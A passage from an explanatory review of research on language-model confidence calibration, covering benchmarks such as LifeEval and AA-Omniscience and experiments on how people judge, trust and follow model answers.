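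Outside researchers can measure calibration themselves, but with fewer tools. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tried to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, but could get no usable probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models. Researchers have to ask such models to state their confidence or sample many answers, and the result then depends on the prompt.

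### Stated confidence against accuracy

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan, then tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The six question sets covered trivia, science, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, reading comprehension, detecting false answers, and life expectancy. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That 9-point gap is an average of very different results. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging answers supplied by the researchers, about half of which were deliberately false. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, every model except the smallest was underconfident. A different mix of questions would have changed the average and could have reversed its sign.

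Two choices in the study's design may have made the models look better calibrated than they are. First, the prompt for multiple-choice questions asked for a probability for every option. This resembles asking for several guesses, which improved calibration in experiments by Tian and colleagues. Second, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that all the models had answered in the required format, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. If the discarded puzzles were harder, the models would have been more overconfident on the full set.

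The life expectancy test, LifeEval, gives the clearest results. Each prompt includes a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables provide the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare this with the model's probability directly, without the noise from marking each answer right or wrong.

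| Model | Type | Stated confidence | Actual probability | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
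| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The last column shows how much a model's overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, while a slope of 1 means confidence does not fall at all, so each point lost in the chance of success adds a point of overconfidence. Claude Haiku 3 stated effectively the same confidence whether it had to come within 1 year of the truth or within 20.

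### How difficulty affects apparent overconfidence

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. It arises whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely. Across all 11 models, average confidence on LifeEval was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. Accuracy rose by 82 points from the hardest questions (1-year) to the easiest (20-year), while confidence rose by only 46.

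Because of this effect, researchers can make a model look overconfident just by choosing hard questions. Removing questions that models already answer correctly can distort the result further. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. To make a test that leading models cannot already pass, the test's makers then remove 600 of the questions it got right. The model is right on 200 of the remaining 400, so it now looks overconfident by 30 points, although its answers have not changed. The distortion is smaller for a model whose mistakes differ from those of the models used to select the questions.

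The difficulty of the questions also limits the measured calibration error, because average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the error rate. *BAS* could measure very large gaps on SimpleQA only because the models got most of the questions wrong.

However, the selection of questions does not explain all overconfidence on hard questions. LifeEval sets the difficulty through the width of the range, regardless of which questions models got wrong, and states that width in the prompt. A model that gives a probability of 34% when the chance is below 10% has failed to use information in the prompt.

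### Reasoning models

On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Better guesses explain little of this difference, because the average probability of success was 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models. Ideal guesses would have reached 56.8%. The reasoning models also stated their confidence in finer steps, with about 61% of their values being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models.

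The advantage of reasoning models over chat models holds within each of the four companies that supplied both, but its cause is uncertain. The prompt told the chat models to work step by step too, so writing out some reasoning was not enough to close the gap. Several chat models are older or smaller than the reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues classed as a chat model, had about the same hard-easy slope as o3.

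LifeEval may also favour reasoning models because a model that remembers roughly how death rates rise with age can calculate the answer, which requires little knowledge of its own limits. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the life tables in training. No such table gives the chance that a model has made a mistake on a mathematics problem, and the results there are much worse. For example, the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested often stated high confidence in wrong answers. Those models are also much smaller than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two studies do not separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

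### The hallucination rate of Artificial Analysis

None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. The most prominent figures for those come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test of factual knowledge, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. The firm designed the test to penalise wrong answers, because ordinary marking encourages guessing. When it released the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

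The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and admissions that the model did not know.

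In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For three of the models, the rate and the net score can be combined to estimate how often the model was wrong.

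| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than either Gemini model, but also many more wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Carbon leads Opus by 54 to 48.

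### Why a low hallucination rate is not calibration

Jackson and colleagues describe their test as a measure of "knowledge calibration", but its formula doesn't use the model's confidence. The rate depends heavily on how sure a model has to be before it answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident on 50 questions and 40% confident on another 50. Its developer could have it answer all 100 questions, or only the 50 on which it is 90% confident.

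| | Answers everything | Answers only at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 45 |
| Wrong | 35 | 5 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 9% |
| ECE of the answers given | 0 | 0 |

The model's knowledge and the accuracy of its confidence are the same in both cases, yet one hallucination rate is eleven times the other. The real hallucination rates are also compatible with either good or bad calibration. If Claude Opus 5.5 stated 79% confidence in every answer it gave, it would be perfectly calibrated on this test despite its hallucination rate of 50%. If Gemini 4 Carbon stated 70% confidence in every answer, it would be underconfident by 23 percentage points despite its rate of 11%.

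A model does not need knowledge to get a low rate either, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In a September ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

A low rate combined with high accuracy, though, is evidence of discrimination. If Gemini 4 Carbon had declined questions at random, its 93% success on the rest would mean that it could have answered about 93% of the whole test correctly. The highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded for any model by then was 68%, so Carbon must have declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong. Similarly, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Declining more questions at random would have lowered accuracy, so it cannot alone explain the change.

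A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it gives no more wrong answers, because the rate is a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly, and that number shrinks as accuracy improves. If accuracy rises from 65% to 70% while wrong answers stay at 17.5% of the total, the hallucination rate goes up from 50% to 58%. The increase from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is about that size, so it does not by itself show that the newer model gives more false answers.

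The rate also varies with the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon on the earlier version of the test. A month later, after the firm had removed questions that most models could answer, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Memorisation of the questions seems a less serious problem, since across 86 models, net scores on the firm's public questions and its private ones differed by only 0.2 points on average.

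Artificial Analysis could measure calibration with the same test by asking each model for its best answer to every question, including those it would otherwise decline, and the probability that the answer is right. The firm already marks the answers, so only the stated probabilities are missing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that all major leaderboards add a calibration column in this way.

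## Experiments on how people judge a model's answers

Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has to judge from the text alone how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared such judgements with the models' own confidence. Each of 301 native English speakers in the United States read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers call this estimate human confidence.

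Some participants judged GPT-3.5's or Google's PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Others judged short answers that GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, gave to TriviaQA questions. The researchers measured the model's confidence by the token probability of the chosen letter for multiple-choice answers and by P(True) for short ones. Participants did not see these confidence scores.

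### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the explanations that the models gave by default.

| Model | ECE, model's confidence | ECE, human confidence | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

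The calibration gap is the difference in ECE between human confidence and the model's confidence, and the discrimination gap is the same difference in AUROC. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, at 0.14 to 0.19. People reading the explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' token probabilities distinguished them much more reliably.

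The calibration gap was less consistent, at about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2 but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on the trivia questions, so its ECE was almost as high as the readers'.

The paper's AUROC calculation may have slightly widened the discrimination gap. The printed formula gives no credit for a tie, while the usual definition gives half. People who answer in round figures produce many ties, so the formula, if applied literally, would understate how well they discriminate.

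### What wording and length do

In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read answers in nine versions. Each version began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and had a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers chose the version regardless of the model's actual confidence.

Each prompt specified a level of certainty, and the model had to justify it. For example, when GPT-3.5 was told to be unsure of a correct answer about two carts that collide and stick together, it wrote that the carts might not move in the same direction.

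Human confidence followed the wording for all three models. Participants were also most confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident in those with short ones (a median of 24 to 34), and least confident in those with none. Yet their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. Both values are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the arbitrary statements of certainty misled people.

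Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers used length as a shallow cue. However, the experiment does not fully isolate length, because a longer explanation also contains more reasons. Readers may have been persuaded partly by the additional reasons, even if those reasons were worthless as evidence.

Later studies have not found a simple effect of length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, after planting a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But each question came with only one answer, so each length had only two or three errors, and some errors may have been easier to spot. In a chat experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that length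 did not predict how far participants were persuaded, although the experiment could not separate the effect of length from that of the other changes made to the answers.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since people respond to expressions of doubt, a model could help them by expressing doubt when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by matching phrases to the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they used "I am not sure" when confidence was 0.65 or lower, "I am somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "I am sure" above that.

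They reused the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the participant happened to have seen the wording that the rule would have chosen. They did not run a new experiment in which everyone saw matched wording. The table compares the results with those for default explanations. The last two columns come from a third experiment, with 81 more people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain.

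| Model | ECE, default | ECE, matched | AUROC, default | AUROC, matched | ECE, matched (third experiment) | AUROC, matched (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.158 | 0.678 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.195 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 | – | – |

Matching narrowed the discrimination gap for every model, and readers of GPT-4o mini's answers ended up better calibrated than the model itself. The improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. When they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, human confidence had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, and the improvement was just over half of that in the table.

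The third experiment shows that the result does not depend on one set of stock phrases. But it used the same method of selecting ratings, so it cannot show how people would respond to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. Participants in these experiments saw "I am sure" attached to answers at random. If the phrase were informative, readers might learn to rely on it more or might stop noticing it.

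Matching did not improve the participants' own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an option themselves after reading the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that option C is probably wrong does not tell someone which of the other three is right. The warning would be more useful to someone who can look up the answer, though whether people act on such warnings is a separate question.

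### The choice of questions and readers

When the study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. To cover all levels of model confidence about equally, they included many more uncertain answers than a random sample would contain. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the chosen questions and 63% of the full set, PaLM 2 on 50% and 51%, and GPT-4o mini on 63% and 85%.

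This could reverse the conclusion for GPT-4o mini. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so participants' average confidence in its answers was at most about 80%. If they had been equally confident on the full set, where 85% of the answers were right, they would have underestimated the model. They might have been more confident on those easier questions, but the experiment cannot show by how much. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the sampling changed accuracy less, and people would probably still have been overconfident.

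AUROC does not depend directly on the share of right answers, so this objection matters less for the discrimination gap. But how well people tell right answers from wrong ones also depends on the questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When participants saw an answer with no explanation or sources, they agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. The paper attributes this to the deliberately difficult questions and does not present it as a general tendency.

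Readers' knowledge of the subject also matters. Most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had no expertise in the subjects. Those who rated their own knowledge more highly were not noticeably better at judging the answers, but self-ratings may be a poor guide to actual knowledge.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test to judge whether answers to competition-style problems were right. Half of the answers were wrong. The students judged 84% correctly when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's justification, a difference of only four judgements out of 152. Readers who can check an answer may therefore be good at telling right from wrong without a justification, and adding one may help little.

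The 2024 results are also limited because the experiments used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are several generations old. Leading models are now right much more often and usually present their reasoning differently, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

### Do explanations create false trust?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on people who had some background in the subject but probably could not check the answers themselves. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged whether the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement.

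One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full working, a summary of that working, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
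| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% | 54% |
| Full working | 75% | 54% | 42% | 60% |
| Summary of working | 66% | 51% | 44% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% |

The paper concludes that showing people the full working or a one-sided argument for the answer persuades them to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points and of right answers by 14. The full working raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. False trust, as the paper measures it, was highest when people saw no explanation.

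Palod and colleagues attribute that result to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group about equally. It seems more likely that explanations helped a little.

Only the two-sided arguments both clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than a few points. They are promising, but showing the full working led to just as many correct judgements. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of up to roughly 14 points could be due to chance.

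Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of correct judgements is also the AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict. This share ranged from 0.54 to 0.60, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with older models and different questions. The result partly replicates their finding that people are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Palod and colleagues did not measure the model's own confidence, so they could not calculate the gap between it and people's judgements.

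Participants were poor at telling whether an explanation had helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the full working. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full working helpful and 36% when they did not, but their judgments were correct less often in the first case (56%) than in the second (67%).

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy in a smaller study, in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. By contrast, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence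 matched the accuracy of their own decisions.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model with informative token probabilities might write explanations that don't convey its uncertainty. Preference tuning may reward detailed, convincing explanations because judges like them. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may generate the text that best fits that answer. Similarly, the tuned models described earlier were more confident in answers presented as their own.

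Zhu, Truong and colleagues provide some evidence for the role of preference tuning, using language models as readers. They looked at wrong answers that a model reader had accepted before seeing the justification. On GSM8K, the justifications exposed 72% of these errors when the answers came from an instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3.1 8B, and 60% after preference tuning with DPO. Zhu, Truong and colleagues suggest that preference tuning made the wrong justifications more fluent and removed cues to the errors. The model readers agreed only moderately with the 19 students, so an experiment with people is needed to confirm this.

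The same model readers did not get better at spotting errors when the wording expressed calibrated confidence. This appears to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' result on matching wording to confidence. The results may differ because the model readers could check the content themselves, whereas the people in the earlier experiments had little besides the wording to go on.

### Labels that show confidence

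A developer could leave the explanation unchanged and display the model's confidence next to it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first asked eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about designs that showed confidence figures such as 85%. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figures meant.

Some interviewees took the chatbot's confidence score as the probability that the response was correct. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated "85%" can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't take it as the probability that the response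 is correct.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared alone or with one of five indicators, such as a label reading "high confidence" or "low confidence", a percentage, or a list of sources.

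The confidence indicators had a small effect. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated responses marked as high-confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Right responses also averaged about 3.77 and wrong ones about 3.62, so the indicators influenced ratings about as much as correctness did.

Warren and colleagues showed high and low confidence equally often with right and wrong answers, so their experiment tests whether people respond to confidence indicators, but not whether accurate indicators would help them. The effects of confidence and correctness did not noticeably interact, so if high confidence had appeared only on right answers and low confidence only on wrong ones, perceived accuracy would have differed by about 0.3 points between the two. That is still a small difference, though people might learn to use a reliable indicator after seeing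 it many times.

After rating the response, participants learned whether it was correct. Correctness then had a very large effect on their trust, while the type of indicator no longer affected it. This result does not count against indicators, because they are useful only before users know whether a response is correct, and in many real conversations users never find out.

Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence responses and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues see this difference as a reason to prefer conservative indicators. But participants who had seen high confidence may have started with more trust to lose. A chatbot that always reported low confidence would also be underconfident, and would not help users decide which answers to check.

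### Why lowering trust is not the same as calibrating it

Many chatbots show a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that warning with a series of cards describing the risks of language models, with examples from conversations about health. Each of 500 American adults saw either the warning or the cards, then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

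The cards lowered trust from an average of 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health-specific risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. But participants' confidence in deciding when to use a language model for health information did not change significantly, averaging 3.97 with the short warning and 3.85 with the cards.

Neither measure shows whether people's trust became more accurate. The trust scale covered things like honesty and willingness to follow advice, so a score of 2.73 is not comparable with the share of answers that are right. The study also did not test whether participants made good decisions about when to rely on the model, so their confidence in those decisions may have been misplaced.

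Zhou, Tu and colleagues nevertheless describe the cards as a possible way to correct miscalibrated trust. In the group that saw only the short warning, people who scored lowest on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted the models most, and the cards brought such people's trust closer to that of better-informed participants. This is plausibly an improvement, but that assumes the better-informed participants trusted the models the right amount, which the study did not check.

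A general fall in trust can leave people poorly calibrated. Suppose, for example, that a reader judges 50 routine answers, of which 90% are right, and 50 difficult ones, of which 50% are right. A warning then lowers the reader's confidence in every answer by 15 points.

| | Share right | Confidence before warning | Confidence after warning | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine answers | 90% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
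| Difficult answers | 50% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| All answers | 70% | 85% | 70% | 70% |

After the warning, average confidence matches accuracy, but the reader is underconfident by 10 points on the routine answers and still overconfident by 10 points on the difficult ones. ECE falls only from 0.15 to 0.10. A stronger warning that lowered confidence by 30 points would return ECE to 0.15, mostly because the reader would doubt too many routine answers. AUROC stays at 0.74 throughout because the order of the confidences never changes. To calibrate the reader, a warning would have to lower confidence by 5 points on the routine answers and 25 on the difficult ones, so it would need information about the particular answer or type of question.

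The cards shifted people's preferences from language models towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but not for emotional companionship. Participants' written comments suggest that they found the information harder to apply to individual answers. Many wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

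## Experiments on when people follow a model's answers

A person who doubts an answer may still use it because checking takes time or they have no better source. The experiments in the previous section mostly asked people how much they believed a model. To find out whether doubt changes behaviour, researchers have to record what people do with the answers and whether they end up right more often.

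### How researchers measure reliance

Agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance, since someone who gives the same answer as the model may have reached it without help. Many experiments therefore ask participants to answer a question before seeing the model's advice, then let them keep or change their answer.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) set out the resulting measures. They exclude cases where the participant's first answer already matched the advice and sort the rest as follows.

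| | Participant switches to the advice | Participant keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Two rates measure whether people rely on a model appropriately, the share of right advice they follow and the share of wrong advice they reject. Someone who follows all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so reliance is appropriate only when both rates are high. In a multiple-choice test, a person who starts with a wrong answer and rejects advice to switch to a different wrong answer counts as having made the right decision, even though their final answer is wrong.

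Bo and colleagues also divide the share of right advice followed by the share of wrong advice followed. A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio can mislead when people follow very little advice. Someone who follows 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, while someone who follows 20% and 5% has a ratio of 4 but ignores most of the right advice.

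For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A person who guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, sees a suggestion of 800 and settles on 700 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the model's makes them think about the question, which may itself reduce overreliance. Many users instead put their question straight to a chatbot. One-stage experiments, which show the advice with the question, are closer to that habit, but they cannot distinguish people who relied on the advice from people who would have given the same answer without it.

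### Advice with scripted confidence

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After a first attempt, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the system to be right on 10 of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles without help.

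The paper calls a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated suggestions, seven had miscalibrated ones, and the remaining five had suggestions with medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

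This tests discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones. On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, every right suggestion came with higher confidence than every wrong one, and on the seven miscalibrated puzzles the order was reversed. An adviser that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it could not supply any of the paper's "calibrated" cases, because those require high confidence when right or low confidence when wrong.

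Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of harmful response. Automation bias compares the number of people who gave up a right answer after receiving wrong advice to the number who kept their answer. Conservatism bias compares the number of people who began with a wrong answer and ignored right advice to the number who took the advice. A value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

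| Confidence of the advice | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |

People followed confident advice more readily than hesitant advice, which helped them when the confident advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong. They did so even though the high and low confidence labels matched the correctness of the advice on only 8 of 15 puzzles. The paper suggests that participants may have sensed these mismatches, but the results don't require that explanation.

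All participants saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between puzzles could explain part of the 18-point difference in gains. The gains also depend on how many suggestions in each set were right, because nobody can improve by adopting a wrong answer.

A short calculation shows when such labels help. Suppose people follow a share *F*_sure of the advice labelled "sure" and a share *F*_unsure of the advice labelled "unsure", whatever it says. If the "sure" label appears on a fraction *s*_right of right advice and *s*_wrong of wrong advice, then

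right advice followed − wrong advice followed = (*F*_sure − *F*_unsure) × (*s*_right − *s*_wrong),

where the left side is a difference between two shares. The benefit is the product of how strongly people respond to the label and how well the label discriminates. If people follow 80% of "sure" advice and 40% of "unsure" advice, a perfect label produces a difference of 40 points and a reversed one a difference of −40. A label that appears on 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice produces 24 points, and one that appears equally often on both produces nothing.

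### When the average confidence is wrong

The level of a model's confidence matters as well, because people can compare it with their own. Suppose someone is 65% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and a model that is right 70% of the time on such questions disagrees. If the two judgements are independent, the person should switch to the model's answer. But if the model understated its confidence as 60%, the person would keep their own.

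Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
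|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Participants were about 5 points less accurate when the scores were 10 points too high or too low. This experiment is much closer to a test of calibration in the usual sense than the puzzle experiment was, provided the three sets of scores ranked the answers equally well.

In another experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues used a practice phase to tell participants whether the adviser was overconfident or underconfident, show them whether each answer was right, and summarise the adviser's overall performance. About three quarters of participants with a miscalibrated adviser now recognised the problem, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Those with an overconfident adviser followed its wrong advice less often but also ignored more of its good advice.

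Participants' trust in the overconfident adviser's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although its predictions were as accurate as before. They would have done best to read each 80% as roughly 70%. Software can easily make that correction, but these participants seem to have concluded instead that the adviser was less capable. The experiment gave them all three kinds of help together, so it cannot show which one reduced their trust.

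### The case for overstated confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, a model might help them more by exaggerating its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou studied this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), using four kinds of yes-or-no judgement: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level.

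The "AI" advice was in fact the average response of earlier participants. It was about 80% accurate, which participants knew, and had a fairly low ECE of 0.074. Even so, people changed their response after receiving advice only 35–56% of the time, depending on the task. Their accuracy rose from 64–73% to 74–77%, so they would have done better on every task by always accepting the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to advice, and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the way of altering the displayed confidence that would most improve people's predicted accuracy. If *A* is the log odds of the recommended answer, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)) for a confidence of *c*, the altered confidence is

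1 / (1 + exp(−(α*A* + β))).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence scores don't change. If both were set to 1, for example, a confidence of 60% would become 80%, 70% would become 86%, and 90% would become 96%. The recommended answer and the ranking of the answers by confidence stay the same, so calibration gets worse but discrimination is unaffected.

In tests with hundreds of people, the altered advice made their final answers more accurate and more confident. The paper attributes this to people not combining probabilities as statistics recommends, so a statistically correct figure can influence them too little. It also acknowledges that the altered figures can mislead users and advises against using the method in practice.

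Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerated confidence can make people accept confident mistakes, especially in demanding or high-stakes work. The concern is reasonable, but their results are weak evidence against the 2022 method, because their harmful cases reversed the ranking of right and wrong advice, which that method preserves.

The photograph experiment by Li and colleagues is a more direct challenge, since overstating confidence by 10 points reduced the benefit of advice. The best explanation for the conflict may be how much advice people were already taking. Participants in the 2022 study underused the adviser even though it was better than them on every task, so overstating its confidence was likely to help. Doing the same would produce more overreliance if the adviser were right less often, or if people already followed most of what they read.

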